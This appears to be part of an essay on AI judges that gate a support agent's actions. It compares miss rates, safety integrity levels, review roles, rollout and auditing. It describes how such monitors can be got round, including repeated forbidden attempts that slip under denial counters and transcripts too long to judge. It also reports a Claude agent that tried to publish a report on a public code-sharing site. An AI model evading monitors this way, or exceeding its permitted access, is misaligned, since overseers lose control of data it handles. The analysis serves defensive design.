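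| | Hurried reviewers, who miss 40 | Careful reviewers, who miss 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 40 | 5 |
| The judge can stop emails, and people approve the rest | 7 to 17 | 1 to 5 |
| The judge alone decides | 17 | 17 |

The low figures in the middle row assume that the judge's misses are unrelated to the reviewers', and the high figures assume that the two overlap as much as possible. Adding the judge can't increase the leaks in that row, because a person still reads everything it allows. Replacing the reviewers with the judge more than halves the leaks in one column and more than triples them in the other.

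This assumes that reviewers stay as careful as before, but they may relax once they know a judge has approved an email. Some blocks also do harm. In the August attack on Claude Code that Willison reported, auto mode sometimes stopped the agent from shutting down a harmful program. The support agent should therefore be free to revoke a link or cancel a queued email without the judge's approval.

Letting the judge block actions is useful even when the agent means well. In one case at Anthropic, an attempt to upload a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. If the judge had been wrong, the user would have lost a minute or two.

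Too many wrong blocks can still lead to harm, because people turn off safeguards that annoy them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. They were reacting to prompts, but frequent false blocks would probably have the same effect. OpenAI gives this risk as a reason for making its code-reviewing model raise fewer false alarms, even though the model then misses slightly more bugs. That tradeoff suits a reviewer that adds to other checks much better than a judge whose approval is the last check.

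### The functional-safety scale

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems also have to decide how often a protective device may fail. The main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, grades each protective function from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. One such function might close a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university course chapter, gives two sets of limits, which work out as follows:

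| Level | If the function has to act less than once a year, it must fail less than | If it has to act more often, it must fail less than |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 | once in 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 time in 100 | once in 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 time in 1,000 | once in 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 time in 10,000 | once in 11,000 years |

The first set limits the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the function has to act. If an attempted violation counts as a demand on the judge, this probability is the miss rate. The calculation also resembles the one for the allowable miss rate:

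```
harmful events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand
```

Most of the published miss rates have already appeared in earlier sections. Vaughan (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, adds OpenAI's result for prompt injection, where Codex's reviewer caught 99.3% of cases. On the first set of limits, the results look like this:

| Judge and test | Miss rate | Divides violations by | Level |
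|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, requests with unclear limits | 81% | 1.2 | None |
| Claude Code, real overreaching actions | 17% | 6 | None |
| Codex, synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% | 10 | SIL 1, barely |
| Claude Code, red-team attacks after the repair | 7% | 14 | SIL 1 |
| Claude Code, synthetic leaks | 5.7% | 18 | SIL 1 |
| Codex, prompt injection | 0.7% | 140 | SIL 2 |

Claude Code's judge reaches SIL 1 on some tests and falls far short on others, so a company can't determine a judge's level without specifying which violations it means. The 81% figure includes violations that never reached the judge. They should count because a SIL applies to the whole protective function, which fails if, for example, a valve never receives the signal to close.

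### Why the comparison flatters a judge

The first set of limits applies only when demands come less than once a year. The support agent attempts 100 violations a year, so the second set applies, and SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in about 11 years. The judge that misses 17 violations a year fails about 190 times as often as that. To meet the limit, it could miss no more than 0.09% of violations, close to the 0.1% the company would need to keep irreversible exposures to one per decade.

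*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison for railways and concludes that AI models, whose target accuracy is typically 80–99%, do not meet the required failure rates. This is probably right, but accuracy is a share of cases and the railway limits are in failures per hour, so comparing them requires knowing how often the system faces a dangerous case. For example, a 99% accurate system that faces one such case in a century would rarely cause an accident.

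The standard requires more than a low failure rate. Failure-rate calculations work best for parts that wear out at random, and they may not reveal design faults. Lundteigen therefore describes further requirements, including documented development steps, independent assessment and continued checks during operation. Most of a judge's misses are probably more like design faults than worn parts. If the judge wrongly classifies "our customer in Leeds" as anonymous, it will tend to make the same mistake every time.

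Careful development isn't enough to justify letting a trained model block actions on its own. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, doesn't permit AI in safety functions, partly because engineers can't review a trained model as they would ordinary code. This may change, as work on a standard for AI is under way. Many engineers had similar doubts about programmable controllers in the 1980s because they worried about hidden software faults, and the industry later developed standards for using them.

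The failure rates also apply only when nobody is looking for weaknesses. A thief who wants the customer list will keep looking for an email that the judge misreads, whereas pressure in a tank doesn't adapt to what the valve handles worst. Engineers in process plants analyse cybersecurity separately. For the support company, no miss rate measured on ordinary traffic can therefore justify relying on the judge alone to stop an attacker.

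The practice of setting the target by the consequences also applies to a company that sends email, though the scale isn't binding on it and most leaks are less serious than an explosion. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds this practice in every safety-critical field it reviews, including aviation, where certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers also divide the required risk reduction among several protections. If the company needs to cut irreversible exposures by a factor of 1,000 and the judge cuts them by a factor of six, other protections, such as limits on which records the agent can open, have to supply the remaining factor of about 170.

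### Better than what?

Companies more often compare a judge with whatever they would do without it. The result depends heavily on the alternative:

| Standard | Violations per year that it allows through | A judge that lets 17 through is |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | Much better |
| Hurried human approval | 33 to 86 | Better |
| Careful review | 5, as assumed above | Worse |
| A budget of 20 reversible slips | 20 | Just good enough |
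| A budget of one irreversible exposure in ten years | 0.1 | 170 times too weak |

The range of miss rates for hurried approval comes from players of Wauters's game, who missed about a third of threats, and Anthropic's testers, who missed 86%. Neither group was reviewing customer email, so the miss rate of the company's own reviewers could fall outside this range.

Anthropic uses the first of these standards when it calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks altogether. The comparison is fair for those people, but it is a poor one for a company that would never have run its agent unchecked and is considering running it unattended only because a judge is available. For that company, all 17 leaks count against the decision to run the agent unattended.

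A comparison of miss rates also does not account for changes in volume. Hurried reviewers might miss 33 of 100 violations where the judge would miss 17, but approval by hand also limits how much an agent can do. If the company removes that limit and the agent's work doubles, attempted violations will double too, and the judge will miss 34, one more than the reviewers did. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users who adopted auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes. That is a benefit, but more actions also create more chances for a violation.

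The company should therefore apply the harm budget first, because it is the only one of these standards that determines whether the remaining harm is acceptable. If several arrangements keep harm within the budget, the company can choose the cheapest. If neither the judge nor the reviewers can do so, choosing the better of the two isn't enough, and the company has to change what the agent can do.

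Human review also varies with what people are asked to approve. Anthropic found that users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This suggests that people read a proposal more carefully when it is larger and comes less often. It doesn't show that they catch more threats in plans, because many of the plan rejections were probably about the approach rather than danger.

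### A decision table

To decide what role the judge should have, the company needs to ask whether someone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, and whether anyone might be trying to cause a breach. The judge could then have one of four roles:

- As the sole gate, the judge stops or permits the action by itself.
- As a gate plus code, the judge can stop the action, but its approval counts only if deterministic checks also pass.
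- As advice to a person, the judge's verdict and reasons go to someone who reads the action and decides.
- The judge is not used when code refuses the action outright, which leaves the judge nothing to decide.

| Worst likely result | Nobody is trying to cause a breach | Someone may be trying |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, small harm | Sole gate | Gate plus code |
| Reversible, large harm | Gate plus code | Advice to a person |
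| Irreversible, small harm | Gate plus code | Gate plus code |
| Irreversible, large harm | Advice to a person | Not used |

These assignments are judgement calls, and a company with an unusually good or bad judge might change some of them. The right-hand column is stricter mainly because an attacker can search for cases the judge misses, while a persuasive email can't change the result of a database lookup. An attacker can also make a reversible action irreversible. Revoking access to a folder prevents harm if an honest colleague hasn't opened it yet, but a thief will already have copied the files. And an attacker can repeat a small harm until it becomes a large one, so the code in the third row needs to limit how many customers' data can leave the company in a day.

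The table gives the most power a judge should have, and tests must still show that the judge is accurate enough to have it. A judge should be the sole gate only if its misses would stay within the harm budget even at the upper end of the interval for its miss rate. Claude Code's judge stays within a budget of 20 slips on average, but it would let about 30 through at the upper end, so the company should wait for a larger test or a better judge before making it the sole gate.

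When code also blocks some violations, the judge's target miss rate applies only to the violations that the code lets through. Suppose the agent attempts 100 irreversible but minor disclosures a year, the code stops 90, and the company can tolerate two. The judge can then miss 20% of the remaining ten. The company has to measure the miss rate on cases like those ten, because the violations that get past code are often the paraphrased and ambiguous ones that are hardest for a model.

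The company should sort actions into rows using facts that code can check, such as the tool, the recipient and the type of record the agent has opened. If the judge decided which emails were harmless enough to skip human review, its approval of those emails would be final.

### Four actions of the support agent

Applied to the support agent, the table gives these results:

| Action | Why it belongs in its row | Role of the judge |
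|---|---|---|
| Share one customer's ticket with a colleague in support | The company can revoke access, and the colleague is trusted | Sole gate |
| Email a customer her own invoice | Nobody can recall the email, and an impostor might have asked for it | Gate plus code |
| Email a supplier about a ticket that includes a customer's medical details | Nobody can recall the email, and the details are sensitive | Advice to a person |
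| Create a public link to the whole customer table | Anyone could copy the data, and this is what a thief would want | Not used |

Before the agent emails the invoice, code checks that the address matches the one on the customer's account and that the agent has opened only her records. The judge then reads the email for anything that shouldn't be there, such as a note from the fraud team. If an impostor asks the agent to send the invoice to a new address, the code blocks the email, however convincing the request is.

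In the supplier's case, an employee reads the finished email alongside any problems the judge flagged. Code can route the email to the employee when the ticket contains a medical field or the agent has opened a record marked as sensitive. The employee needs to read the email even when the judge flags nothing, because otherwise the judge's approval will become final in practice.

This works only if few emails need human review. Out of 10 million actions a year, sending 0.1% to people would mean 10,000 reviews, or 40 each working day, which a small team could read properly. Sending 1% would mean 400 a day, and reviewers would probably start clicking through them without reading carefully, as Anthropic's testers did after many prompts.

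An employee with a real need for the public link can create it outside the agent, under the company's ordinary controls. Claude Code's hard deny on leaks works similarly. Claude Code also lets a company have a person make the final decision for chosen tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, no mode automatically approves a tool that matches an explicit "ask" rule, and "deny" rules block in every mode.

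### Introducing the judge in stages

The company should start with a shadow deployment, in which the judge's verdicts have no effect and the existing checks stay in place. In one month, the larger company's agent would take about 833,000 actions, and a judge with a false-block rate of 0.4% would flag about 3,300 of them. Violations are so rare that the flag rate is close to the false-block rate, so the company can quickly get a good estimate of the false-block rate from the log. Someone should still read a few hundred flags to find out whose work the judge would interrupt.

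A month of shadow deployment provides much less evidence about misses, because the agent would attempt only about eight violations and the judge would miss one or two of them. Shadow deployment can therefore show within weeks whether the judge should have the power to stop actions, but the decision about final approval must depend mainly on the labelled test and the red-teaming.

Shadow deployment also can't show how the agent or its users will react to a block. Noyan describes a small model that predicts which permissions an agent needs for a task. The model was too cautious, which did no harm in observe-only mode, but enforcing its decisions would have removed a needed permission in 21% of tasks. Using a fixed list instead of the model to decide one permission, sending external email, reduced that to 18% and made the granted permissions more accurate. This was only a proof of concept, but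 it supports using code wherever the condition is exact.

After the shadow deployment, the company can let the judge stop actions while people continue to approve the rest. This stage shows how often the agent retries and whether employees look for ways around the judge. The company should make the judge's approval final only after this stage, starting with the reversible, minor actions in the first row of the table.

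### When the judge fails or keeps saying no

A judge sometimes returns no verdict. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three causes in Codex: a transcript too long for the reviewer to read, an answer that was cut off, and a lost network connection. The safe response is to block the action, because an attacker could otherwise get an email through by making it too long to judge.

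The system should record a timeout separately from a denial, because retrying is sensible after a timeout but may be an attempt to get around a denial. Until a fix in April 2026, Codex users couldn't tell the two apart on screen. OpenAI now also tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe.

A longer outage needs its own plan. In functional safety, when a protective function is out of service, the operator has to use other measures until it works again. The support company could hold outgoing email in a queue and have people approve anything urgent. It shouldn't let the agent continue unchecked, because an outage can last long enough for someone to exploit it.

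Repeated denials should bring in a person, but some ways of counting them can miss an agent that keeps trying. In OpenAI's Codex, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixes harmless requests with forbidden ones may never reach the limit of three in a row. Codex also stops the agent after ten denials in 50 reviews, but an agent that tried something forbidden in every sixth request would stay below that limit too. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, nine attempts within those 50 reviews would give the agent an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. The support company could instead count denials by outcome, and call a manager after the second blocked attempt to send the same customer's data.

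Employees also need a way to appeal. The appeal should go to someone with authority over the data, other than the person who asked the agent to send the email. This reviewer should see the finished email and be able to approve only that email. Appeals provide new test cases, but they reveal only the false blocks that somebody cared enough to appeal. According to OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials, and people have little reason to appeal those. To measure false blocks, the company therefore has to review a random sample of all blocks.

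### Looking for misses

After launch, the company has to keep auditing actions the judge allowed, because that is the only way to find violations that the judge missed and nobody reported. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor misses in open-ended real use.

Suppose the judge allows 200,000 outside emails a year and 17 of them are leaks. If auditors read a random 3,000, they will most likely find no leaks. By the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with as many as 200 leaks a year. An audit of this size can't confirm that the judge is performing as well as expected, but it has a 95% chance of finding at least one leak if the judge has become bad enough to miss 200.

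As with the labelled test, an extra random sample from the riskiest group helps. If 5,000 emails have an attachment and a new recipient, and 12 of the 17 leaks are among them, reading a random 1,000 of these emails gives about a 93% chance of finding at least one leak. The auditors should have access to the customer database and the attachments, so that they don't repeat mistakes the judge made because it lacked that information.

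The company should decide in advance what a finding will trigger. Plant operators record each failure of a safety function, recalculate its failure rate and make changes if the rate no longer meets the target. The support company could do the same for the judge every quarter. After one confirmed serious leak, it could also stop letting the judge give final approval for that type of action, while still letting the judge block it.

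The company will know to retest after changing the rule, the model, the judge's inputs or the agent's tools. But Noyan points out that when a company rents a model, the provider can update it without the company knowing and alter the balance between its two kinds of error. The company can ask the provider for a fixed version, and it can run the same 200 labelled cases every day to detect changes. If the judge changes 4% to 5% of its verdicts between identical runs, as auto mode did, eight to ten changed verdicts a day are normal and 20 would call for an investigation.

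While the company retests, it should keep using the old judge or return approvals to people. Someone outside the project should check the results. Lundteigen describes an independent assessment that process plants have to complete before start-up and repeat during operation, for example every five years. A judge may need one every few months, because companies replace models much more often than plants replace valves.

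### How developers limit their own judges

Auto mode is now the default for many users, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, because a system that relies on classification can't eliminate risk. This advice fits the decision table, where a person decides on large, irreversible actions. In August, Anthropic also left the mode optional for business customers on its Enterprise plan and cloud services, to give their administrators time to review the new default.

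Anthropic went further in November 2026 with a different kind of judge, its misuse classifiers, which are filters that stop people from using a model to cause harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve these classifiers. He explained that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the training delay.

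Misuse classifiers judge what users ask for and what the model answers, so the pause is not direct evidence of auto mode's error rates. Amodei's explanation also gives no figure for the required standard, so outsiders cannot check how far the filters fell short. But the decision follows the logic of a harm budget, in which a filter that is good enough for one model can be too weak for a more capable one because each miss could do more damage.

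The support company will face a smaller version of this decision whenever it gives its agent a new tool. For example, the agent may now email only one customer at a time, and someone may propose letting it send mass mailings. A single violation that the judge misses could then expose thousands of people. The company should hold back the new tool until the judge and the code around it have passed a test for mass mailings, even if the judge has worked well on everything else.
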